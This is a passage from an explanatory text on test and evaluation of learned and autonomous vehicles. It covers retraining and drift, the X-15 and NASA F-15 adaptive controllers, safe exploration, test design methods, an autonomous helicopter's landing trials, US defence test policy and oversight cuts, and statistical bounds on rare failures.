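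The argument that autonomous cars will save lives is strong for a system that is already safer than human drivers, but weaker for a prototype. A few thousand test cars prevent few deaths, so most of the benefit comes from getting a safe product into wide use sooner. Cutting safeguards may not speed that up. Uber removed the second operator from each test car so it could test more cars, and then a crash stopped its road testing for nine months. Cruise lost its California permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

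Developers cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, but the American range standard suggests a fairer test of a road trial than a promise of future benefits. Its limit on the public's risk would mean that a prototype with its safeguards should be no more dangerous to bystanders than an ordinary car with a competent driver. A developer can come closer to this with an attentive crew, low speeds and independent emergency braking, long before the software is good enough to drive alone. These precautions make the trial slower and more expensive, but most of that burden falls on the developer, who chose to run it.

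## What if the system changes between or during trials?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software. After any update, a test team has to work out how much of its earlier evidence still applies. For a learned component, this depends on whether the model is frozen, retrained between trials or still learning while it operates. A frozen model keeps the same weights, the internal numbers set during training. Engineers retrain a model by adjusting its weights with new data or a new reward. A model that learns in operation adjusts its own weights during the flight or drive.

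| Earlier evidence | Frozen model | Model retrained between trials | Model learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of an independent termination system | Still count | Still count | Still count |
| Tests of the airframe and engine | Still count | Count if the new model stays within the loads and speeds tested | Count while the model stays within them |
| Tests of the model's behaviour | Count in similar conditions | Show what to test again | Describe the model at the time of the test |
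| Hours without a crash | Count in similar conditions | Belong to the old version | Belong to a changing series of models |

Freezing a model makes its faults easier to investigate, because engineers can replay the recorded inputs and usually get the same command again. Even with a frozen model, though, a new camera on the vehicle or cloudier weather at the range can change how often the model fails.

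Retraining makes earlier flights much weaker evidence about the current controller. Suppose the imagined company retrains its jet's controller every 100 flight hours and completes 3,000 hours without a crash. If all 30 versions were equally reliable, the company could claim a crash rate below about 0.001 per hour. But the newest version has flown at most 100 hours, which alone support only a bound of about 0.03 per hour. To justify a figure between the two, the company would need to know how similar the versions are.

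### Why fixing one behaviour can change another

A neural network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so correcting one response can shift others. A controller with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it calculates how many degrees to bank from the apparent size of the leader and the brightness of the sky behind it:

bank = 2 × size + 1 × brightness

The controller gives size a weight of 2 and brightness a weight of 1. In front of a bright cloud, where size is 1 and brightness is 2, it banks 4 degrees, but the engineers want 9. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this raises both to 3. Close behind the leader on a dull day, where size is 3 and brightness is 1, the controller used to bank 7 degrees. It now banks 12, although the engineers gave it no new data about dull days.

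A large network can often distinguish such situations, especially if engineers mix old examples with the new ones. But the engineers can't tell from the new examples alone which of the network's other responses have changed.

A small change in the reward can have wide effects. Suppose the jet earns 100 points for following a turning leader on the inside of the turn and 98 for following on the outside. The engineers add a 3-point penalty for steep banking, which only the inside path requires. The inside path now earns 97, so the jet takes the outside path on every such turn. It may fly closer to the range boundary and see the leader from angles that were rare in its training.

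Moments when a person took over mark where the model went wrong, which makes them a promising source of new training data, but people often react late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, points out that a recording of a late takeover may combine the model's poor driving with the human correction that followed. A model that copies the whole recording could learn to approach the hazard and then swerve. The researchers therefore create extra training examples in which the correction starts earlier.

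Good records help when a system changes between or during trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording who was in control, what the model proposed and what the robot actually did. If a person had to intervene, the run counts as assisted, even if the model then finished it alone.

### Controlling changes between trials

Version control lets a team know exactly which model is on the vehicle. The team stores each model with its training data, reward function, training program and random-number settings. It also calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the model file, and checks it against the fingerprint in the flight approval. Version control matters most in a fast programme such as the X-62A's, where engineers sometimes produced new software within a day. If a new version behaves badly, the team can return to the last good one.

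A regression test repeats tests that an earlier version passed, to find out whether a change has broken anything. A lower total number of failures does not necessarily mean that the new version is safer. Suppose the old controller fails 15 of 1,000 simulated pursuits and the new one fails 10, but four of those 10 are pursuits that the old one completed. If the old controller only lost sight of the leader in its 15 failures, and the new one turns towards the leader in those four, the update has made the jet more dangerous.

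Regression tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include, so a retrained controller also has to repeat the build-up, from simulation to a crewed leader. The steps can go faster than the first time because the aircraft, radio links and procedures haven't changed.

Repeating everything after every small change would still exhaust most budgets, so the company and the range can agree in advance how much review each kind of change needs. Retraining on more data from the same camera might need only regression tests and a shortened build-up, while a new reward, a new sensor or wider command limits would need a fresh hazard analysis and the range's approval. Retraining should leave the termination rules and the onboard monitor unchanged, so that a mistake in the new data can't weaken them.

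### Drift and forgetting

A vehicle that learns in operation could adapt to an enemy's new tactics without waiting for engineers to retrain it. The Department of Defense calls this "dynamic learning" and considers it not yet widespread. Its guidebook warns that test results give only a "snapshot" of such a system. In the guidebook's example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but testers would need to check whether the vehicle still crosses brown ground such as a dirt road.

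The guidebook describes two ways continued learning can degrade a working system. In drift, performance gradually moves away from what the mission needs, at least in some conditions. In catastrophic forgetting, new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greatest for rare but important situations. A vehicle that keeps adjusting its weights during months of clear weather may overwrite what it learned about fog.

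Testers can save a copy of the weights after each trip, run regression tests on the copy and restore an earlier version if the results get worse. If the vehicle uses only approved copies, it is in effect retrained between trials instead of learning in operation. This is much safer, but the vehicle can't adapt within a trip. For projects that need that ability, the guidebook recommends methods including testing after delivery and run-time assurance. A monitor is a useful backstop because its limits can stay the same when the controller changes.

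### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

Aircraft that adjust their own controls are older than learned flight software. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which changed its own gains in flight. A gain sets how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. The aircraft needed high gains in thin air, where its control surfaces had little effect, and lower gains in thicker air. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller raised its gains until it detected signs of instability, then lowered them.

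This was a fixed rule for adjusting a few numbers, far simpler than a neural network. But testers faced the same difficulty, because the controller's settings depended on what had happened earlier in the flight.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew an X-15 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to an experimental probe in the wing tip. Managers had not required tests of the probe in flight-like conditions because they did not consider it critical to the flight. A minute after launch, the probe's motor began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. During the disturbance, Adams had no reliable control, and the aircraft's nose swung away from its direction of travel. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, at nearly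 five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of its spin after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, the controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

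Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when changing to manual control, but he was under an extremely heavy workload and apparently forgot. Ground staff could very likely have saved the flight by ending it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The adaptive controller removed what may have been the last chance to recover, though it did not start the accident.

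NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports benefits from the controller and high reliability over the aircraft's 65 flights. That record is compatible with the fatal accident on the 65th flight, because 64 flights without a loss can't rule out a true loss rate as high as about one in 21. Those flights also provided little evidence about how the controller would behave in an inverted dive after a spin. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Without a count of all such flights, one accident is little evidence of how dangerous adaptive control is in general.

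### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006 NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning during flight. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe two kinds of simulated damage. In one, software changed how the small wings near the nose moved, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so that a command to raise the nose also rolled the aircraft.

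The network adjusted the commands of a conventional controller. It had 23 weights, very few by modern standards, but testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would have taken 2²³ tests, or about 8.4 million. The team instead limited the network's influence by capping the weights and making it ignore errors inside a "dead zone", so that it wouldn't keep adapting to small disturbances. A safety monitor called a floating limiter allowed small, quick commands and large, slow ones, but disengaged the network if it kept commanding a large, quick change.

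The team first flew the conventional research controller, then switched on the network with no simulated failures, then added failures from mild to severe. It also practised disengaging the network during turns and rolls. All flights stayed below the speed of sound, and the team tested learning at only one combination of height and speed. It chose manoeuvres that it expected to produce no more than 70 per cent of the structure's design load, but a few aileron loads reached 84 per cent because the control surfaces were working in unusual combinations. A retrained controller could also cause higher loads than expected on an airframe that passed its original tests.

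The results were mixed. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) gives two pilots' ratings for holding a precise position beside another aircraft, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The tail's trim position is its setting for steady flight.

| Where the tail surface froze | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
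|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

Learning often made the aircraft's nose respond better but did not consistently improve the pilots' ratings. In the two cases Pilot B rated 7, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other and produced a rolling oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that a larger change to a single weight would have restored a normal roll response in the case they examined. The network never made that change because the roll errors fell inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would let the network correct the oscillation but could also make it too sensitive.

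The pilots were learning too. Pilot A rated the first flight with the frozen tail much worse than a later one, although the network was off both times. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who haven't practised with milder failures. The network's recent history also mattered. On one flight, Pilot A noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds, so ratings taken at the start of that flight and a minute later would have applied to different controllers.

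Bomben and colleagues also found that abrupt stick movements tended to push the network towards high gains, which could cause limit cycles. The X-15's controller had the same weakness. The F-15 trials are good evidence that a team can contain a small learning system with a pilot aboard and a conventional controller to fall back on. They are much weaker evidence that learning helps after unforeseen damage, because the system needed a great deal of tuning to work even with failures the engineers had chosen.

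### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't fully predict. In safe exploration, it tries only actions that it predicts, with high confidence, to be safe. Researchers often start from a constrained objective:

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

π is the policy, the rule for choosing the system's actions. *R* is the expected total reward for one run, *C* is the expected total cost, and *d* is the most cost the designers will accept. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds the stricter condition that the limit must hold in every run during training, while the policy is still poor.

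Even then, a limit on expected cost permits accidents. Suppose a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit *d* is 0.01. A jet that collides on one flight in 100 meets the limit on every flight, yet it has an 87 per cent chance of at least one collision in 200 flights. Combining serious and minor costs can hide how many collisions the limit allows. If breaking a speed limit costs 1, a collision costs 100 and *d* is 2, a jet that never speeds could collide once in 50 flights and still comply.

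Other methods judge each action before the system takes it. Suppose the jet must stay at least 50 metres behind its leader. The jet predicts that a familiar manoeuvre will bring it to 80 metres, give or take 20, so the worst case is 60 metres and it may proceed. For a new manoeuvre, it predicts 90 metres, give or take 50. The expected gap is larger, but the worst case is only 40 metres, so the jet must not try it. If data from safe flights later reduce the uncertainty to 30 metres, the worst case becomes 60 metres and the jet may try the manoeuvre, so the set of permitted actions grows as the jet learns.

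Researchers have several ways to make such predictions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the safety limits across several plausible models of how the robot moves. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) maintains a route back to a known set of safe states while the system learns. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a real drone through a canyon while it learned about unknown disturbances and adjusted its safety limits to match.

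Limiting the risk of each step is stricter than limiting the total only if the limit per step is very low. With 1,000 steps in a flight and a collision risk of one in 1,000 at each, the total risk could reach 63 per cent. Wendl and colleagues therefore use a running total. Before each action, their method adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the further cost if a conservative policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches *d*, the conservative policy takes over at once. They prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit with high probability, provided the conservative policy is safe from the start and the vehicle's true behaviour lies within the model's stated uncertainty. If the jet's model leaves out the leader's wake, for example, the proof may not apply when the jet flies into the wake.

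### Learning on real robots and roads

Experiments on robot arms show how much these methods can help. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained an arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. If its filter predicted that an action was dangerous, or if the prediction was too uncertain to rely on, the filter replaced the action with a recovery movement. Shithil and Liu trained the arm three times with each method, for three hours each time, and then tested each policy 50 times.

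| Protection during training | Average unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for unsafe events, with a different learning method | 37 | 70% |
| Older filter, predicted danger only | 35 | 68% |
| New filter, predicted danger only | 32 | 66% |
| New filter, predicted danger and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Checking for uncertainty improved the finished policy and roughly halved the number of unsafe events, but there were still 15 in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. The filter detected 82 per cent of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee zero violations.

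*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on three tasks, including pushing a fragile object past a wall. In 50 training episodes per task, the method led to an average of 73.1 per cent fewer failures needing human intervention than the same kind of learning without protection.

Both teams trained their danger predictors on examples of failure, and Li and colleagues deliberately steered their robot into some of those failures. This is practical when a failure means replacing a cheap object. The imagined company can't crash dozens of jets to collect examples, so it would have to simulate most of them and accept the reality gap. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulation study that reduced robots' falls during training, states that its method replaces neither emergency stops nor human supervision.

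*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that learned to drive on campus roads at Tianjin University in China, supervised throughout by a human driver who could take over at any time. It learned from the driver's corrections over 100,000 steps, at ten steps per second. For the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved largely at random and the driver took over frequently. Takeovers then became less frequent, but rose sharply at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle began to meet more pedestrians, cyclists and cars. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route without help.

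The takeover rate rose at 50,000 steps after falling on easier roads, which shows how misleading a falling rate can be. *Physical AI* adds that fewer interventions need not mean progress if failures increase, as they might when a supervisor trusts the system too much. During the random phase, the driver was also the main protection for anyone nearby. Starting with a policy trained in simulation, or on a closed track, could have kept much of that phase away from other road users.

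## How can a test exercise what the system has learned?

A safe test can miss the behaviour it is meant to examine. Test teams script flights to avoid surprises, but the script may also keep the vehicle away from the situations its learned component exists to handle. If the imagined jet always flies 300 metres below its leader, the team never sees how it behaves close behind another aircraft at the same height. Safety limits can also stop the jet before the team sees what it would have done.

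### What a safety limit can hide

In the earlier example of a jet closing on its leader at 20 metres per second, the monitor acts at a gap of 130 metres in case the leader slows down. If the learned controller would brake at 110 metres, the monitor interrupts every approach before then, and the team never sees the controller brake.

Braking at 110 metres would leave a gap of 70 metres if the leader held its speed, but only 10 metres if the leader slowed at 3 metres per second squared. These two runs look the same in a count of interventions, although the controller would have stayed well clear of the leader in one and nearly hit it in the other.

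Removing the monitor would show the difference but put the leader at risk. The monitor also helps here, because the Department of Defense expects run-time assurance to let teams fly more aggressive tests than they otherwise would.

### Letting the controller show more

The easiest remedy is to record both the controller's original command and the command the monitor let through at every moment. The first difference between them is the most informative, because once the monitor has slowed the jet, the controller is responding to a situation it would not have reached by itself. Its later commands therefore don't show how the run would have ended without the monitor. To find out, engineers can load the state of both aircraft at the first difference into a simulator, switch off the monitor and let the controller finish. The result then depends on the simulator only for the last few seconds of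 the run.

If the jet follows a simulated leader, the team can relax the distance limit, let the controller make its mistake, and record the collision. This works best when the jet receives the leader's position by radio. If it relies on a camera, engineers have to insert an artificial aircraft into every image, and the controller may respond to flaws in the picture. On the ground, a team can use soft obstacles that a real camera can see, such as a foam pedestrian.

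For tests of low flying, extra height gives the controller room to make mistakes. The team can give the controller a false ground level 1,000 metres above the altitude limit that the monitor protects. If the jet dives at 100 metres per second and doesn't pull up, it passes through the false ground unharmed. The monitor needs 520 metres to recover from that dive, so the team can watch the controller for another 4.8 seconds below the false ground before the monitor acts.

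Height also makes the test less realistic. At 6,000 metres the air is about half as dense as at sea level, so the jet responds differently to its controls, and the camera records a distant landscape instead of the nearby ground the controller is meant to handle. Testing at height also requires a range with a larger empty area.

### More combinations than anyone can fly

Even when a controller is free to act, a test shows only how it behaves in the conditions the team chose. Repeating the same run a hundred times shows how much the results vary in one situation but adds almost nothing to coverage, the range of conditions in which testers understand the system.

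The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of factors that vary. If ten factors, such as distance, speed and light, each have three levels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and testing each for ten minutes would take almost 10,000 flight hours. Nineteen such factors give more than a billion combinations, and 26 give about 2.5 trillion. Having this many factors is realistic, since the Department of Defense lists nine or more for weather alone, plus terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

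Simulation can cover far more scenarios than flying can, and the guidebook mentions the possibility of examining trillions of them on powerful computers. Those simulations would have to run very fast, and therefore simplify the world. Even at a tenth of a second each, a trillion would occupy 10,000 processors for almost four months.

Code coverage, a common software measure, records how much of a program has run during testing, not how many conditions the tests have covered. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so one short flight could run nearly all of its code and still leave almost all of its behaviour untested.

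### Covering arrays

A covering array is a small set of runs that includes every combination of any two factors' levels. For the imagined jet, four factors at three levels give 81 combinations, but these nine runs include every pair:

| Run | Distance behind leader | Leader's bank | Sky behind leader | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 m | None | Blue | 130 m/s |
| 2 | 200 m | Left | Grey | 150 m/s |
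| 3 | 200 m | Right | Bright cloud | 170 m/s |
| 4 | 250 m | None | Grey | 170 m/s |
| 5 | 250 m | Left | Bright cloud | 130 m/s |
| 6 | 250 m | Right | Blue | 150 m/s |
| 7 | 300 m | None | Bright cloud | 150 m/s |
| 8 | 300 m | Left | Blue | 170 m/s |
| 9 | 300 m | Right | Grey | 130 m/s |

If the jet fails whenever its leader banks right in front of a bright cloud, run 3 will reveal the fault. But if it fails only when the leader banks right in front of a bright cloud at a distance of 250 metres, the jet would pass the whole set, because no run includes all three conditions. Runs 3, 5 and 6 each include two of them.

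For ten factors at three levels each, about 15 runs are enough to include every pair of levels from different factors, but not every triple. There are 3,240 possible triples and each run contains 120 of them, so 15 runs can cover at most 1,800, or 56 per cent. Covering them all would take at least 27 runs, and in practice more.

Covering arrays are very efficient at detecting faults caused by two settings together, but less useful for finding which settings are the cause. If run 5 fails, any of its six pairs could be responsible, or a larger combination, so engineers have to repeat the run while changing one factor at a time. A single run may also miss a fault that appears only on some attempts.

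### Spreading runs across a range

The nine runs use only three distances, so they would also miss a fault that appears only at 225 metres. A space-filling design spreads its runs as evenly as possible across the whole range of each factor instead of using fixed levels. In one common version, the Latin hypercube, a team with 100 runs divides each factor's range into 100 bands and places one run in each band. The runs then cover 100 different distances, 100 speeds and 100 sun angles.

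A test design can cover the full range of each factor and still miss many combinations of them. If the shortest distance is always paired with the lowest speed, the next shortest with the next lowest, and so on, the runs fill every band but never include a fast approach at short distance. Designers therefore also choose combinations that are far apart from one another.

Even perfectly spread test runs leave large gaps. If a fault depends on three factors and occurs only within a tenth of the range of each, it fills one of 1,000 equal cells, and a hundred runs can reach at most 100 of them. Space-filling designs are therefore better at showing the general pattern of a controller's behaviour than at finding failures confined to a small range of conditions.

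### Searching for the edge of failure

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test, so it doesn't spend most of its runs where the jet easily succeeds. It usually takes place in simulation and follows these steps:

1. The team chooses the factors, their ranges and a score. For the jet, the score could be its closest distance to the leader, with anything below 50 metres counting as a failure.
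2. A space-filling design supplies the first runs.
3. A program fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the score for conditions that the team hasn't tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The program picks the condition where the model is least sure whether the jet would pass or fail.
5. The simulator runs that condition, and the program adds the result and fits the model again.
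6. The search repeats steps 4 and 5 until the predicted boundary between success and failure stops moving, or the budget runs out.

For step 4, the program can divide the gap between the predicted score and the 50-metre limit by the uncertainty, and choose the condition with the smallest result:

| Condition | Predicted closest distance | Uncertainty | Gap to the limit ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
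| Slow approach, steady leader | 120 m | 10 m | 7.0 |
| Fast approach, steady leader | 62 m | 10 m | 1.2 |
| Fast approach, turning leader | 80 m | 40 m | 0.75 |

The program would choose the turning leader because the model's prediction for that case is so uncertain, even though the predicted distance is larger than for the steady leader.

Suppose the jet passes when it closes at 10 metres per second and fails at 42, with only one boundary between those speeds. A search that tests the midpoint and halves the interval each time can locate the boundary to within 1 metre per second in five runs, whereas testing every whole number in between would take 31.

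This works only if there is a single boundary. If the controller fails at 250 metres but not at 200 or 300, a smooth model may confidently predict success at 250, and the search will never test that distance. Teams can reduce this danger by reserving some runs for random conditions, including those where the model is confident. They also have to remember that the search was designed to find failures, so if 40 of 100 searched runs fail, the jet doesn't have a 40 per cent failure rate.

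An adversarial search looks for situations that make the system fail. For example, a second program could fly the simulated leader and earn a reward whenever the jet comes too close. Engineers have to restrict this program to manoeuvres that a real leader could fly, because otherwise it may earn the reward with turns that would tear a real aircraft apart. Simpler attacks are also useful. In fuzz testing, a program sends random or unexpected inputs, such as a position report with an impossible speed. In failure path testing, engineers deliberately cut a network connection or use up the computer's memory. Both methods check whether the vehicle fails safely when its data or equipment goes wrong.

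Search results are useful only if the simulator is accurate enough, as the Department of Defense acknowledges in its advice on boundary testing. The department recommends starting with large batches of simple tests on separate components, then discarding conditions in which the system is already known to fail or easily succeed, and saving expensive tests for the rest. In live flight, a sensible team would start well on the safe side of the predicted boundary and compare the measured distance with the prediction after each run. If they differ, the real boundary may be closer than the simulator predicted, and the team needs to correct the simulator before continuing.

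### Sound decisions and lucky ones

A test run can end well for the wrong reason. The jet might turn away from its leader at the right moment because it mistook the edge of a cloud for the leader's wing. On a clear day, it would not turn. A tester who recorded only the two flight paths would count the run as a success.

The Department of Defense also recommends recording what happens inside the system, a practice it calls cognitive instrumentation. The vehicle logs its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. With that record, engineers can often tell whether a mistake came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The work takes money and special tools, and it can produce more data than analysts can handle. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera recording 30 images per second produces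 about 670 gigabytes an hour.

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, describes a UH-1 test helicopter that chose its own landing spots with a laser scanner. Its software drew a map of the ground in which green meant safe, red marked an object, orange marked ground too close to one, and blue or purple meant too steep or rough. Grey, yellow and teal marked places where the scanner had seen no object but didn't yet have enough data to rule one out. This record let testers distinguish a landing on ground the system had checked from one on ground that merely happened to be clear.

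In one test, a team member drove a golf cart into the landing area as the helicopter approached. A new orange patch appeared on the map, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. The map is good evidence that the helicopter left because of the cart.

Engineers can learn less from such records when the system is a neural network. They may see that the network detected both the leader and a cloud without knowing which caused the turn. They can test this by changing one thing at a time, for example by editing the cloud out of the recorded images and running the network again. If the turn disappears, the cloud mattered. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation generated by another program, though the edited images may be unlike anything the camera would record.

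### The helicopter that refused to land

Costello and colleagues examined whether existing flight-test methods could support a safety clearance for an aircraft that makes a pilot's decisions. They studied a helicopter from a US Navy research programme on resupplying marines in the field. They reviewed the records of 21 flights between December 2017 and May 2018 and judged them as if the Navy had been testing the aircraft for service. A test pilot was aboard every flight and could take over.

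The team treated the first six flights, at Quantico in Virginia, as developmental tests. They set out plastic equipment cases as obstacles, and the helicopter had to find a clear spot with a slope below 3 degrees. The pass mark was 25 landings without a safety problem, and the helicopter made 33. The main weakness was that the software stopped looking as soon as it found an acceptable spot. It once chose a place too close to a road and once a place too close to people on the ground. Both places met the software's written requirements, but the pilot took over and landed elsewhere.

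The other 15 flights were operational tests during a Marine Corps exercise at Twentynine Palms, in the Californian desert. Marines chose the landing areas, and nobody cleared them. The helicopter made 46 landings, including one in a dust cloud that hid the ground. The developers had feared that such conditions would defeat the laser scanner.

Ordinary plants caused more trouble than the dust. The software treated any object 11 inches (28 centimetres) tall as an obstacle, so it would not land among small shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored or expected the rotor's wind to blow away. On the first desert flight, it rejected two of four landing areas. When marines in a brushy area needed water, the pilot had to land by hand. On another flight, marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, as their procedures required. The software classified the sandbags as obstacles and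 picked a different place.

Senior naval officers who certify helicopter pilots agreed unanimously that the system had not shown the judgement they expect of a pilot. The researchers concluded that it was unsuitable for the mission and that the Navy would not have cleared it, although none of its decisions would have caused an unsafe landing.

The result shows both kinds of conflict between safety and realism. The scripted flights could not reveal the problem with shrubs because the team used cleared ground and plastic cases. A covering array would not have helped unless somebody had thought to include vegetation as a factor. The software's own margins then kept the helicopter from being used to its full capability. For example, the software accepted slopes of only 3 degrees, although a UH-1 can land on 6.

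This is strong evidence that a system can pass a well-run scripted test and then fail at its job in the field. It is weaker evidence about learned systems, because the behaviour that failed came from programmed rules. Engineers could raise the 11-inch limit by changing a number, whereas a learned detector that confused shrubs with rocks would need new data and retraining. The software was also a technology demonstration that nobody intended for service, and one pilot flew every test. The existing methods found the weaknesses, but late, when they were expensive to fix.

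Costello and colleagues suggest that officials might clear an autonomous aircraft based on what it will *not* do. Navy and Marine helicopter pilots already check a landing area's size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and the power available. In a form of run-time assurance, the software could choose freely within limits on those six items and return to a known, simple behaviour when it reached one of them. This would keep the helicopter safe but would not, by itself, have ensured that the water was delivered.

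### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, is the main American policy on operational tests of autonomous and learning systems. It requires testers to define the full range of conditions a system will operate in and to explain, with evidence, how well it performs across that range. It lists combinatorial testing, the family of methods that includes covering arrays, as one technique they can use. Testers must also record unexpected behaviour and combine live vehicles with simulation to explore failures safely.

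One of the most useful rules is that testers must keep an independent set of test examples that shares nothing with the training data and that the developer never sees. Some of these examples must also be unlike anything in training. If the imagined company knew the 15 runs of a covering array in advance, it could train the jet on those runs and pass without improving its performance on anything else. Keeping the examples secret prevents this, though testers need a new set once the developer learns what was in the old one.

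Test plans must also specify when and how often the developer retrains a model, including any training during a test. Testers have to check whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would cover a camera system that had learned to recognise ships, but not the learned steering of the imagined jet or agents like those that flew the XQ-58A in 2023. This leaves the learned controllers that are hardest to test without specific operational-test rules.

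The manual was still official policy in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed it with its original date and no recorded changes. It probably still applies in late 2026, though it may have changed since July.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, has lost most of its civilian staff. Congress created it in 1983 to give an independent view of whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

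In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

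The office's list of programmes to oversee has shrunk as well, although accounts differ. A letter from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), says the list fell from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90. The letter's figures fit better with 90 removals, since taking 90 from 265 leaves about 175.

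Fast-track programmes receive particularly little attention. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a route designed to field equipment quickly. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid certain tests.

The manual's requirements still apply despite the cuts, and the armed services' own test organisations do most of the testing. Range commanders and their safety staff make the range safety decisions, so the cuts do not directly weaken range safety. GAO's findings do not single out AI, so the effect on learned systems is a reasonable inference. Somebody has to judge whether the secret test data differ enough from the training data, or whether 15 runs cover enough. A reviewer with too many programmes and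 no background in machine learning is likely to miss a weak argument.

Outsiders have also lost a way to check. According to the letter, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website by the end of July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever the annual report is classified or restricted. The letter asked the department when it would put the reports back.

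## How much can a trial show about rare failures?

A short trial can reveal that a vehicle fails often, but even a long trial is weak evidence that the vehicle almost never fails. Earlier sections used three divided by the number of crash-free hours as an upper bound on the imagined jet's crash rate. That rule comes from a short calculation, and the steps show where the rule can mislead.

### The failure-free bound

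Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Divide a test of *T* hours into *n* very short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λ*T*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ.

As the intervals get shorter, the chance of no crash approaches e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. A jet that crashes once in 100 hours on average therefore has a 37 per cent chance of flying 100 hours without a crash.

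To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, engineers usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/*T*.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on what engineers knew before the test.

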